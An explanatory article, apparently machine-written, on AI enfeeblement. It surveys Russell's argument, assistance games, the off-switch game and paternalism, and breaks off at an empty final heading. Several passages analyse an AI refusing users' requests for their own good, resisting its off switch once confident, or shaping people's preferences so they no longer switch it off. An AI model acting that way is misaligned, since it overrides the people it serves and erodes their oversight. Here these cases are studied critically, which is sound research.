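# Enfeeblement: the risk that people who rely on AI lose the ability and the will to shape their future

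## What enfeeblement means

Enfeeblement happens when people rely on AI so much that they lose the ability or the will to run their own lives and societies. It can happen even if the AI works as intended and nobody means any harm. People might let software do their arithmetic, then write their letters, then choose their investments and settle their disputes. Each step would save effort, but after a generation or two hardly anyone could do these things unaided, or would want to. If the software then broke down or did something people disliked, there might be nobody who knew how to take over.

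The idea is older than computers, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did much to bring it into current debates about AI. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) discusses it in the last chapter (pp. 254–256). Most of the book is about a different danger, machines that escape human control because their designers gave them the wrong goal, and Russell proposes a remedy for it. Enfeeblement could arise even if that remedy works.

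### Russell's remedy for machines out of control

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". Designers give a machine an explicit objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve it. In the same way, reinforcement learning maximises a reward, control theory minimises a cost, and statistics minimises a loss. But people are bad at writing down what they want. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 podcast interview with Russell, the host Robert Wiblin gives the example of a video recommender built to increase viewing time. Its designers would expect it to find videos that people like. Russell says such systems also learned to push viewers towards strong political opinions, because people with strong opinions click more predictably. Wiblin concedes that nobody can be sure how much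 damage this has done. A fixed objective also gives almost any capable machine a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

Russell would replace the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

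The safety comes mainly from the second principle, as an example with invented figures shows. A household robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the robot instead announces the plan first and lets the owner switch it off, an owner who can tell good plans from bad ones will stop a bad one, and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore serves its own objective best by leaving the off switch working. A robot certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting, because it would learn nothing from the owner's veto.

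The sum depends on the owner being competent. If the owner judges plans correctly only half the time, waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 point, less than the 2 points from going ahead. A safeguard that relies on human judgement weakens as that judgement gets worse, so even someone who cares only about keeping machines in check has a reason to worry about enfeeblement.

### "The Machine Stops" and WALL-E

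Russell uses two stories to show what the result might look like. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in a small room, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, medicine, music and conversation by screen. Vashti is a lecturer who never meets her audiences. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit him in person, which she finds distasteful. He tells her that he exercised until he was strong enough to climb to the surface without permission, and that the Machine's repair apparatus dragged him back down. Years later, people have begun to worship the Machine. Then the music sounds wrong, the bathwater smells and the beds fail to appear. The repair apparatus is also broken, and no one understands the Machine as a whole. When it stops, everyone underground dies, and only outcasts on the surface survive.

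Russell told Wiblin that in Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", things had gone wrong long before the machine broke down. People had almost no purposeful activity left, and Russell called that "another disaster", alongside nuclear war and climate change.

The Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) has a happier ending. Seven centuries after people abandoned an Earth buried in rubbish, their descendants live on a cruise ship in space. Robots feed them and carry them about in floating chairs, and they have grown too heavy and weak to walk easily. The captain reads out announcements while an autopilot runs the ship. When a probe brings back a living plant, proof that Earth can support life again, the autopilot blocks the return because of a secret, centuries-old order from the head of the company that built the ship. The captain struggles to his feet and switches it off, and the passengers go home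 and learn to farm.

Forster's people have lost knowledge that nobody can recover in time, whereas the film's passengers have mostly lost muscle and interest, and the ship's computer still holds everything they need to learn. How bad enfeeblement would be depends a good deal on which of these losses is more likely.

### Four definitions

Writers on AI risk use the word in different ways. For Russell, it means that people stop passing on their civilisation because machines can run it without them. This could happen even if people's natural abilities didn't decline, because children would grow up without learning how it works and would have no one to teach them.

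Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "human enfeeblement" for scenarios in which people become physically or mentally weaker as a result of assistance or interference from AI. Their concern is human extinction, and weakness alone need not kill anyone, so they class enfeeblement among the social conditions that make a fatal mistake more likely. People with impaired judgement, in impaired institutions, would mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherited. They might fail to notice that a new AI system was too powerful to stop or had the wrong goals, or they might release such a system by accident. Like Russell, Critch and Krueger see enfeeblement as a possible side effect of success, because an AI system that serves one person well could take on so many tasks that the person's own abilities decline.

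An advantage of this definition is that researchers can measure what it describes. Critch and Krueger want agreed metrics for attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, so that researchers could detect a general decline early. They admit that most existing research on media technology and health was observational, which makes it hard to establish causes. But the metrics could miss Russell's case entirely, because a population might score well on working memory and still not know how to run a power grid.

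Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, focus on self-government. They describe know-how eroding as people delegate important functions to machines, until humanity "loses the ability to self-govern" and depends on machines completely. They also cite *WALL-E*. Their appendix reverses the order. There, organisations cede control to AI to keep up with a faster world, and people become economically irrelevant and only then lose the incentive to learn. Other writers have since built this into a theory of gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures stop needing people. Both accounts could be true at once, in which case the loss of knowledge and the loss of control would speed each other up. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that such a world would be bad according to objective list theory. This theory holds that certain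 things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them, so contentment would not make up for what Vashti lacks.

The loosest of the four definitions comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database at MIT. Peter Slattery and colleagues created its classification by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definition of category 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and also AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". Enfeeblement is only one of these outcomes, so the category also includes people who merely feel powerless.

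### Competence and control

Enfeeblement can involve a loss of competence, meaning the knowledge and skill a person has without a machine's help, or a loss of control over what happens. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may no longer be able to cross town without it. The driver has lost a skill but still has control, because they pick the destination and can ignore the directions. A loan officer whose bank lets a scoring model make the final decision still has the skill to see that a refusal is a mistake, but has no control over the outcome. Both cases also appear in the stories. Kuno makes himself strong but still cannot leave, while the captain in *WALL-E* knows almost nothing about Earth but can still barely reach the switch.

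The difference matters for evidence, because an experiment showing that people lose a skill when a machine takes over the task does not directly show who is in charge. It also matters for remedies, because practice restores skill but would not help the loan officer, who needs the authority to overrule the model. Still, the two problems are connected. Delegation means letting a machine do a task while keeping the power to take it back, and that power is worth little if nobody can do the task. A city may have the legal right to cancel its contract for AI-run water treatment, but it will probably renew if its last engineer retired years ago.

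### What enfeeblement is not

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. In the everyday sense of those words, dominated people are in someone else's power, incapacitated people cannot act effectively even when nobody stops them, and disenfranchised people have lost their say in decisions that affect them. Enfeeblement is mostly incapacitation. People can be dominated without becoming less capable, as in an AI takeover, where AI systems seize power against people's wishes, or when a dictator misuses AI to police a population.

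Losing a job to a machine is not in itself any of these kinds of disempowerment, but job loss on a large enough scale starts to look like disenfranchisement. Critch and Krueger treat economic displacement as a separate risk from enfeeblement. They imagine automated companies that mine, manufacture and trade among themselves until the economy can grow without people. People would then have no bargaining power, however skilled they were.

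A rough way to tell enfeeblement from other risks of AI is to imagine that the machines vanish overnight. People ruled by a hostile AI, or by a dictator who depended on one, would be free. Workers whom machines had recently displaced would find employers desperate to rehire them. Enfeebled people would be helpless, like Vashti when the Machine stops in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops". The test becomes less clear over time, since people who have been out of work for thirty years may have forgotten how to do their jobs, and whoever owns a system can easily exploit people who cannot manage without it.

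### How experts rate the risk

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess all 24 categories in the AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the panel's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they claimed expertise in, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or entrenched authoritarian rule.

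Of the panel's 272 members, 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency, the joint third-highest number. It was not among the five risks rated most severe, whose average scores ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5 if governments and companies added no new precautions. The panel gave dangerous AI capabilities, one of those five, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Assuming governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, it gave loss of human agency a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Under that assumption, all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance, and only five stayed above 10%.

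A chance of at least 5% within five years is high for an event on that scale, and probably an overestimate. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts' written comments show that they understood the category differently. One feared a rise in suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. Another gave a 10% chance of catastrophe on current trends and still 5% with precautions, because cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. A third expected the problem to be neglected for five years, and thought that might be the period when people could still prevent the worst of it.

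The study may also understate enfeeblement in Russell's sense. Its severity scale covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not the loss of skill or knowledge. Five years is also a short time for a process that might take generations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may suit security threats better than gradual social change. The neighbouring category, overreliance on AI, ranked 20th of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the experts were asked to name the three risks that concerned them most.

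## Russell's argument that good machines could still weaken us

Expert ratings show how worried people are, but they don't explain how a society with well-behaved machines would lose the ability to run itself. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, offers an explanation in the last three pages of the main text (pp. 254–256). The passage is short and conversational. Set out as numbered premises, it goes roughly like this:

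1. A civilisation survives only if each new generation learns it afresh. Paper can carry knowledge from one person to the next, but it does nothing until somebody reads and understands it.
2. That is changing. People can increasingly put their knowledge into machines that apply it unaided, and such machines could run a civilisation by themselves.
3. People put themselves through years of hard learning mainly because they and their societies need the results. When the need disappears, most of the learning will too.
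4. Once that has happened, the process is "very hard to reverse".
5. Well-designed machines would understand the danger and refuse to do everything for people, but people might well overrule them.
6. For any one person it can seem pointless to spend years acquiring skills that machines already have. If everyone thinks that way, humanity loses its autonomy, meaning its ability to make its own decisions and act on them.

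The first two premises are fairly safe. A manual can't repair a bridge by itself, and software already does many jobs that used to require a trained person. The argument depends much more on the claims that usefulness drives learning, that the loss is collective, that it is hard to undo, and that people would override a machine's refusal.

### A trillion years of learning

Russell tries to quantify what people stand to lose. More than 100 billion people have lived on Earth, and he estimates that they have spent about a trillion person-years, or about ten years each, learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. He doesn't show how he calculated the total.

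Ten years is a reasonable average. Many of those people died as small children, but anyone who grew up to farm, weave or build spent well over ten years learning and then teaching. If half of them died too young to learn much and the other half put in twenty years each, the total is still a trillion years. An average of five years would give half a trillion and an average of twenty would give two trillion, so the order of magnitude holds. In the 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell used the same figure for learning alone, so he evidently doesn't mean it to be exact.

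Most of Russell's trillion person-years, though, went on relearning the same things, because every generation has to learn to talk, count and cook. The total covers all the learning needed to keep civilisation going since the beginning, and restarting it after a break might take far less. The people alive today need roughly 80 billion person-years to carry it on (eight billion people at ten years each), which is 8% of Russell's total. If machines still held the knowledge and could teach it, a generation that wanted it back could presumably regain it with a similar effort.

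So the claim that the process is hard to reverse needs more support than the size of the figure. It could be hard to reverse because the machines fail and the knowledge is lost with them, as in Forster's "The Machine Stops", or because the knowledge stays available but nobody wants it. Russell's case relies mostly on the second possibility, since people who had stopped learning would still have no practical reason to start again. Parents who had never studied anything difficult would also find it hard to persuade their children to try.

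### Would people stop learning?

Societies reward learning with everything from school grades to Nobel prizes. Russell told 80,000 Hours that he thinks this esteem for learning exists mostly because learning is useful, though someone might trace it to the Enlightenment. If learning stopped being useful, he expects the esteem would "decay very rapidly" unless people took steps to preserve it. In a 2020 interview with Carnegie Council, he said that people now have an incentive to acquire skills because civilisation would collapse within a generation if they stopped, but that it wouldn't collapse if machines had all the skills.

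Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that people learn plenty of things out of curiosity that have no bearing on their jobs, and that AI systems might devise much more entertaining ways to teach them. Russell replied that curiosity depends on a person's surroundings. He said children who grow up in the wild without other people don't write poetry or try to learn physics, and that scientific curiosity took thousands of years of culture to develop.

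This reply isn't enough to support Russell's argument. Abandoned children lack language, parents and nearly everything else, so their case shows that curiosity depends on culture, but not that a culture must have a practical reason to value learning. People looked after by machines would still have families, languages and libraries.

Russell makes a better point when he says that what people find fulfilling varies widely between societies. His example is the Incas, some of whom apparently dragged ropes studded with thorns across their tongues. If people are that adaptable, a future society might honour scholarship with no practical use, or something as undemanding as a good party. The claim about incentives is therefore most plausible as a prediction of what happens if nobody intervenes. Russell doesn't think it is inevitable and suggests that the remedy would have to be cultural rather than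 technical, but he told Wiblin that he had no solution.

### Why controlling the machines would not be enough

Russell imagines an objection from a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results. The objection is that enfeeblement is plainly a bad result, so suitably designed machines would never cause it. Russell accepts this. He believes that in the long run people prefer not to become helpless, so he expects that "machines will say no" sometimes if they are built to serve people's preferences.

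But "myopic, lazy humans may disagree", and they could get their way. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) discusses assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine helps a person whose goals it must learn. A machine that solves such a game lets people switch it off, which Russell calls the core of the control problem. Suppose such a machine declines to write a student's essays because she would be better off learning to write. She can turn it off and look for one that will write them. Its makers, who want to keep her as a customer, can change the next version so that it no longer declines. Russell told Carnegie Council that short-sighted people will always say "No, no, tie my shoelaces", and that they may try to design AI without the ability to stand back. He thought this would probably be a bad idea in the long run.

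In this example, the designers gave the machine the right objective, it gave good advice and the off switch worked. People then used their control over it to remove a restraint that was good for them. Russell therefore treats enfeeblement as a separate risk, one that could arise even after the control problem has been completely solved.

Russell doesn't resolve a tension between protecting people's competence and leaving them in control. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he distinguishes what people do from what they prefer. People burn fossil fuels, for instance, but they don't prefer an Earth that is mostly uninhabitable for centuries, and Russell hopes that AI could help them notice the discrepancy. But a machine of Russell's kind leaves its off switch working only because it can learn from a person's veto. If it already knows that the student hates writing essays but will later be glad she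 learned, it learns very little when she tries to switch it off. It would then have some reason to resist for her own good, which would protect her competence but take away some of her control. Giving way would do the reverse.

Researchers can't yet settle mathematically whether a machine should help people or hold back for their own good. In The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast interview, the host Steven Bartlett suggested that a truly wise machine might refuse to fetch his car keys in case his muscles wasted away. Russell agreed but called this "version 2.0". He said that, at least under idealised conditions, researchers can already solve the mathematical problem of designing version 1.0, a machine that follows his three principles.

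### Short-sightedness and the tragedy of the commons

Russell gives two reasons why people would choose badly, but he doesn't distinguish between them. One is that they are lazy and short-sighted. The other is a tragedy of the commons, as when herders who share a pasture each gain by adding another cow, but together ruin the grass.

Russell described to Bartlett a scene from the television series *Humans* that shows why the two are different. Robots in the series can do almost everything. When a clever teenager's parents suggest she go into medicine, she asks why she should bother, since qualifying would take her seven years and takes a robot seven seconds. She isn't obviously being lazy, because seven years is a lot to give up and her decision will make practically no difference to whether anyone understands medicine fifty years from now. But if every bright teenager reasons as she does,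 there will eventually be no human doctor who can tell whether the robots are treating people properly.

A short-sighted person would give up learning even with nobody else around, and would regret it. Good advice from a machine might help. The teenager might regret the general loss of medical knowledge just as much, but advice wouldn't help her, because she can't preserve medicine by studying it alone. She would need some assurance that other people were studying too.

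The commons explanation is the more troubling of the two because it doesn't require anyone to be foolish, but it also covers less. Someone who can't follow a contract or judge a doctor's recommendation suffers the consequences personally, and so has a reason to learn regardless of what others do. But individuals have little reason to help maintain a shared supply of people who know enough about power grids, medicine and law to supervise the machines that run them. It is an open question how many such people would be needed. Russell's conclusion follows if *everyone* stops learning. If a few thousand enthusiasts in each field kept going, humanity as a whole might keep its competence, although everybody else would then depend on the enthusiasts as well as on the machines.

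### Tying shoelaces

Russell says a machine that refuses a request is like a parent. Once a child is no longer helpless, the parent has to keep adjusting the balance between doing everything for the child and leaving the child alone. At some point the child realises that the parent can tie the child's shoelaces but is choosing not to.

The comparison with parents explains how refusing can be a way of helping, but Russell has never seemed comfortable with it. In *Human Compatible*, he suspects that humanity will not live forever like a child under far superior machines, partly because children cannot switch their parents off. He doesn't think people will be like pets or zoo animals either, and concludes that nothing in the present world resembles our future relationship with beneficial intelligent machines. A year later he was less sure, and asked Carnegie Council whether there was any way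 to avoid AI systems becoming, in some sense, our parents. In 2025, when he discussed the shoelace example again with Bartlett, he said the analogy wasn't perfect.

The off switch makes a difference to people's dignity, since they would be taking advice from something they could dismiss. But it also removes what makes a parent's refusal work. A five-year-old whose father won't tie her laces has little choice but to learn, whereas an adult could replace a machine that refused to help. The comparison also fails because parents hold back so that their children will one day manage without them, and most children do. People living with machines that remained far more capable than they were would never reach that point. They would have to keep practising things the machine could do better, indefinitely, just for the value of being able to do them.

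### From lost knowledge to lost purpose

In interviews in late 2025 and early 2026, Russell put less weight on knowledge and more on purpose. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Damian Whitworth asked him what would happen if people succeeded in making superintelligent AI safe, and it cured diseases and ended drudgery. Russell replied that there was still the question of whether it would "vitiate human civilisation and leave us all purposeless". He wondered why people would get out of bed or go to school.

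Russell told Bartlett that he had asked hundreds of AI researchers, economists, futurists and science fiction writers to describe a good world in which AI does all the work, and that none of them could. The closest description he knows is in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines are devoted to human interests. Even there, he estimates, only about 0.001% of people have a real purpose, which is to extend the frontiers of their civilisation, and everyone else is desperate to join them.

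This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Russell himself points out, it is hard to write a plot about a utopia. He also argues that societies can drift into futures that nobody would have chosen. He likes to say that hunter-gatherers would have laughed at a story in which people travel to windowless boxes and repeat the same task thousands of times a day. But hunter-gatherers would have been just as bad at imagining the good parts of modern life, such as antibiotics and public libraries.

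Bartlett observed that comfortable people already run marathons for the challenge. Russell agreed that being able to do things has real value, but called such hobbies "purely selfish". He said people also work to feel useful to others, and gave the example of hospice volunteers, who find it rewarding to keep dying people company. He therefore expects jobs based on understanding other people to matter much more. He had told 80,000 Hours something similar in 2020, adding that childcare is badly paid partly because nobody has spent trillions of dollars working out how to do it well, as people have with surgery and mobile phones. Such jobs would give people a practical reason to go on learning, which softens his original argument somewhat, but they wouldn't produce many people who could run a power grid.

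Russell has also changed his account of who makes the choice. In *Human Compatible*, individuals neglect to learn because learning is hard and machines are convenient, whereas in an interview with Handelsblatt (2026) he described companies replacing people who would rather stay. In his example, shareholders notice that a competitor's AI chief executive has more knowledge and answers a thousand emails in three seconds, so they decide to get rid of their human one. The person who loses control in this case may be neither lazy nor short-sighted. Russell added that a law could reserve such jobs for people, and he was willing to bet that politicians would protect their own profession first.

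Most of the attention Russell gets is still for his warnings about extinction. Bove (2026), for example, reported his charge that large technology companies are gambling with the future of the species. But Russell also told Bartlett that he doesn't want anything resembling artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas, until there are solid answers both on safety and on how societies would flourish alongside it. He would accept a fifty-year pause to find them, noting that institutions are slow and that Oxford took 125 years to approve a degree in geography.

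Russell told Bartlett that if people couldn't flourish alongside even perfectly designed machines, the machines would disappear, because that would be best for us. They might remain available for a real emergency, such as an approaching asteroid. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2019, since people who would overrule a machine for refusing to tie their shoelaces are unlikely to let it disappear altogether.

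## The view that aligned machines would protect human autonomy

Aligned AI does what the people it serves want or would want. If people would regret losing their abilities, then an AI that lets them become helpless doesn't seem to be serving them well, and enfeeblement looks like another way for alignment to fail. An aligned AI would foresee the danger and keep them capable.

Although Russell is pessimistic about lazy humans, he told 80,000 Hours in 2020 that the first of his three principles already covers enfeeblement, because people's long-run wish to stay capable is a preference like any other. Similarly, he thinks robots don't need Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells them to protect their own existence, because a machine that serves people will keep itself in working order whenever that is useful to them.

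The argument is attractive because designers wouldn't need to list the abilities worth keeping. But it assumes that people want to keep their abilities, which Russell treats as a plain fact. This is probably true of some abilities and false of others. Many people would hate to lose the ability to judge a contract but would happily never fill in another tax return. So even if the view is right, it predicts that people will keep the abilities they would miss and lose many others.

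### Extrapolated volition and fun theory

People may ask for something they would not want if they knew more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, gives a simple example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B, since he would have asked for B if he had known. A helper who knows the truth could tell Fred, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond to box A. The helper could also let him open the wrong box so that he chooses more carefully next time. Fred would then miss out on the diamond but gain some competence, and whether that counts as help depends on which he would rather have.

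Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humankind's extrapolated volition, which is roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He expected self-reliance to be among the values that survived this extrapolation. He wanted to avoid the outcome of Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people from harm and pain without regard for their liberty. He also hoped that, as people became wiser, their decisions would match their volitions, and their direct votes could then replace the machine's extrapolation.

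Yudkowsky returned to self-reliance in his essays on fun theory, which ask what would make life worth living once technology could remove most hardship. *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes living by one's own strength as being able to steer one's own future, even if imperfectly. Help can interfere with this by breaking the link between what people choose and what happens to them. If a program silently corrects a chess player's blunders, she wins more games, but the wins are no longer really hers. Help that never fails also removes the pressure to use one's own strength. A machine that took this into account would sometimes not help, even when it could improve the result. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2004 that such a machine might set a few background rules, simple enough for people to learn, and leave the details of individual lives alone.

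### The assistance game defined

Yudkowsky didn't say how to calculate a volition. Assistance games, the mathematical models behind Russell's three principles, make a simpler version of the problem precise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define one as a game between a person H and a machine R with these parts:

- a set of states *s* that the world can be in
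- a set of actions for each player, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ
- a rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) giving the probability of each next state
- a parameter *θ* that describes the person's goals
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which both players receive
- a starting distribution *P*₀(*s*, *θ*)
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The person knows *θ*, but the machine starts with only a probability distribution over it, which it updates by observing the person's actions. Both players try to maximise the same discounted total of rewards, so both have a reason to help the machine learn *θ*.

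Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples. But a machine that saw two staples might infer that she strongly prefers them and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 at first, but a machine that interprets the signal correctly will make 50 of each, worth 50.

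Russell's argument can be put in mathematical form by letting the state *s* include what the person is able to do. If *θ* gives weight to states in which she can manage her own affairs, a machine that maximises the shared reward will sometimes teach her a task instead of doing it for her, even if nobody has written a rule about autonomy.

Computing the best strategy is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about *θ*, which makes the problem far easier than most games with hidden information. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a few earlier studies used small grid worlds, with about ten goal parameters at most and goals such as collecting lemons. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version of the game, which over time achieve at least about 63%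 of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for cases where a single step can settle the machine's uncertainty, which excludes uncertainty about whether somebody will be glad at sixty to have learned a skill at twenty.

### Why machines defer less as they grow certain

The household robot described earlier let its owner veto its plan because the veto told it something. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version. Let *U* be the plan's value to the person, with doing nothing worth zero, and let *π*(*U*) be the probability that the person allows a plan of that value. The machine's gain from waiting for permission is

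Δ = E[*π*(*U*)·*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The first term is the average value if the person decides, and the second is the value of the better option, going ahead or doing nothing. If the person judges perfectly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Russell's book in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and adds a case in which the assistant is more confident. The table extends these calculations to an assistant that is certain and to an Alice who makes mistakes. In the last column, she is assumed to be equally likely to reject a good hotel and to approve a bad one.

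| What the assistant believes the hotel is worth to Alice | Book at once | Ask a perfect judge | Gain from asking | Asking stops paying if Alice errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60, equally likely | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% of the time |
| Anything from −10 to 90, equally likely | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% of the time |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% of the time |

The more confident an assistant is, the less bad judgement it will accept from people before it stops deferring to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and people err mostly on unimportant choices. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Keeping a machine permanently unsure wouldn't solve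 the problem, because the machine would then be of little use.

Neth gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, for instance because its designers built it to guard against worst cases, including misleading evidence. It might also mishear Alice, which has the same effect as Alice making a mistake.

This is a problem for the view that aligned machines would protect autonomy. An assistant that has worked for someone for twenty years will be confident about her preferences, and her own judgement may have got worse if she has relied on the assistant all that time. Both changes reduce its reason to ask. A defender can answer that the sums leave out Alice's feelings about being bypassed. Suppose she errs 5% of the time in the second case. Asking is then worth 38.45, less than the 40 from booking at once. But if she dislikes not being asked, and this reduces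 the value of booking by 2 points to 38, the assistant should ask. The machine will respect her control as long as it has learned that she values control for its own sake.

### Momentary and considered preferences

A person's momentary preferences are what they want now, and their considered preferences are what they would want after informed reflection. The difference between the two can matter a great deal.

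A man's assistant does his household accounts and could teach him to do them himself. Learning would take a one-time effort of 30 units. After that, he would gain 1 unit of autonomy every day, because he would understand his finances and could change his plans without help. If he discounts the future at a rate *r* per day, gaining 1 unit a day forever is worth 1/*r* to him today.

At the end of a long day, he discounts at 5% a day. The stream is then worth about 1/0.05 = 20 units, which is less than 30, so he tells the assistant to do the accounts. On a quiet Sunday he discounts at 2%, the stream is worth about 1/0.02 = 50 units, and he would accept the lesson. An assistant that serves his momentary preferences does the accounts, since teaching him would leave him 10 units worse off at the 5% rate, while one that serves his considered preferences teaches him, for a gain of 20 units at the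 2% rate. If the assistant doesn't know which rate reflects what he really wants, it should teach him whenever it gives the 2% rate a probability of more than one third.

Asking the man won't establish whether he wants to learn, because his answer depends on when he is asked. Watching him may mislead the assistant too. The off-switch paper treats human error as random noise, which averages out over many observations, but impatience biases his choices in the same direction every evening. After a hundred refusals, an assistant that treated his errors as noise would be nearly certain that he didn't want to learn.

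Both discount rates are extreme. At 2% a day, a benefit a year away counts for less than a thousandth of its full value, and hardly anyone would defend that on reflection. At 5% a year, the stream of daily benefits would be worth more than 7,000 units. So if the man would value the ability at all, his considered preferences favour the lesson by a wide margin. But if he would decide on reflection that he doesn't care about doing accounts, the daily benefit is zero and the lesson isn't worthwhile at any discount rate.

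### Reliance can change what people want

In the standard assistance game, a person's preferences, *θ*, never change, but real preferences do, and a machine can cause the change. Suppose the assistant does the accounts for five years and the man gradually loses interest, until being able to do them is worth only 0.2 units a day to him. Even at the low discount rate of 2%, that ability is now worth 10 units in total, less than the 30 he would still lose by taking the lesson. An assistant that serves his current considered preferences will keep doing the accounts, and he will not object.

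In this story the assistant didn't set out to change him, but Neth points out that a machine might have a reason to change people. People are easier to serve when their preferences are easy to satisfy. If the machine changes them so that they no longer want to use its off switch, the switch doesn't protect them.

The natural response is to judge the machine by preferences it hasn't shaped. Yudkowsky would have the extrapolation include predictable regrets, so that the machine changes course now if people would later be horrified. This would catch many bad changes, but it could miss enfeeblement, because enfeebled people might never be horrified. In "The Machine Stops", Vashti is satisfied with her room until the Machine begins to fail.

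Judging changes by people's original preferences would identify the problem in her case, but it would also block changes for the better. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He notes that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, partly because it had abolished slavery, so a machine that followed their preferences would have opposed abolition.

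A more modest rule is to keep options open when it isn't clear what people will want, as Yudkowsky intended his system to do with decisions that humanity hasn't yet made. In the example, this rule favours the lesson, because a man who can do his accounts may stop whenever he likes, while one who never learned has to find the 30 units before he can start. The rule can't save every skill, because nobody has time to learn everything, but it gives a machine a reason to resist changes that would be hard to undo.

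The argument works less well for children who grow up with such machines. In his introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked how children who never have to do anything would learn enough to work out what they want AI to do. If they have hardly any experience of running their own lives, a machine would have to guess what they would think with more experience, and nobody could easily check the guess.

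### The objection from paternalism

If a man asks an AI assistant to do his accounts and it insists on teaching him to do them himself, it has overruled him for his own good. Protecting people's autonomy by ignoring their instructions seems self-defeating, and the machine may be wrong about what they would want.

Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because people are bad at guessing each other's deeper wishes and too fond of meddling. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a machine that can grant any wish. If a genie warned Fred that his wish would kill him, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting him.

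Doing someone's accounts isn't deadly, so the rule for friends seems the right one here. Yudkowsky's notion of distance helps to apply it. A volition is at a short distance if the person would accept it as soon as someone explained it, and at a long distance if they would find it incomprehensible. The distance is short when the assistant reminds the man that he said on Sunday he wanted to learn this. It is very long if the assistant withholds help because of what he might believe after ten years of philosophy, and he would be right to resent that.

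A machine also has options other than refusing. It could offer the lesson first and do the accounts if he declines, or ask him on Sunday whether he wants it to refuse to do them during the week. If he says yes, the refusal on Wednesday follows his own instruction. This answers the objection for people who would accept such an arrangement. If someone has thought it over and wants to be looked after, the machine has to choose between the person's competence and wishes, and an assistant that serves considered preferences should follow the wishes.

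### Switching to a machine that complies

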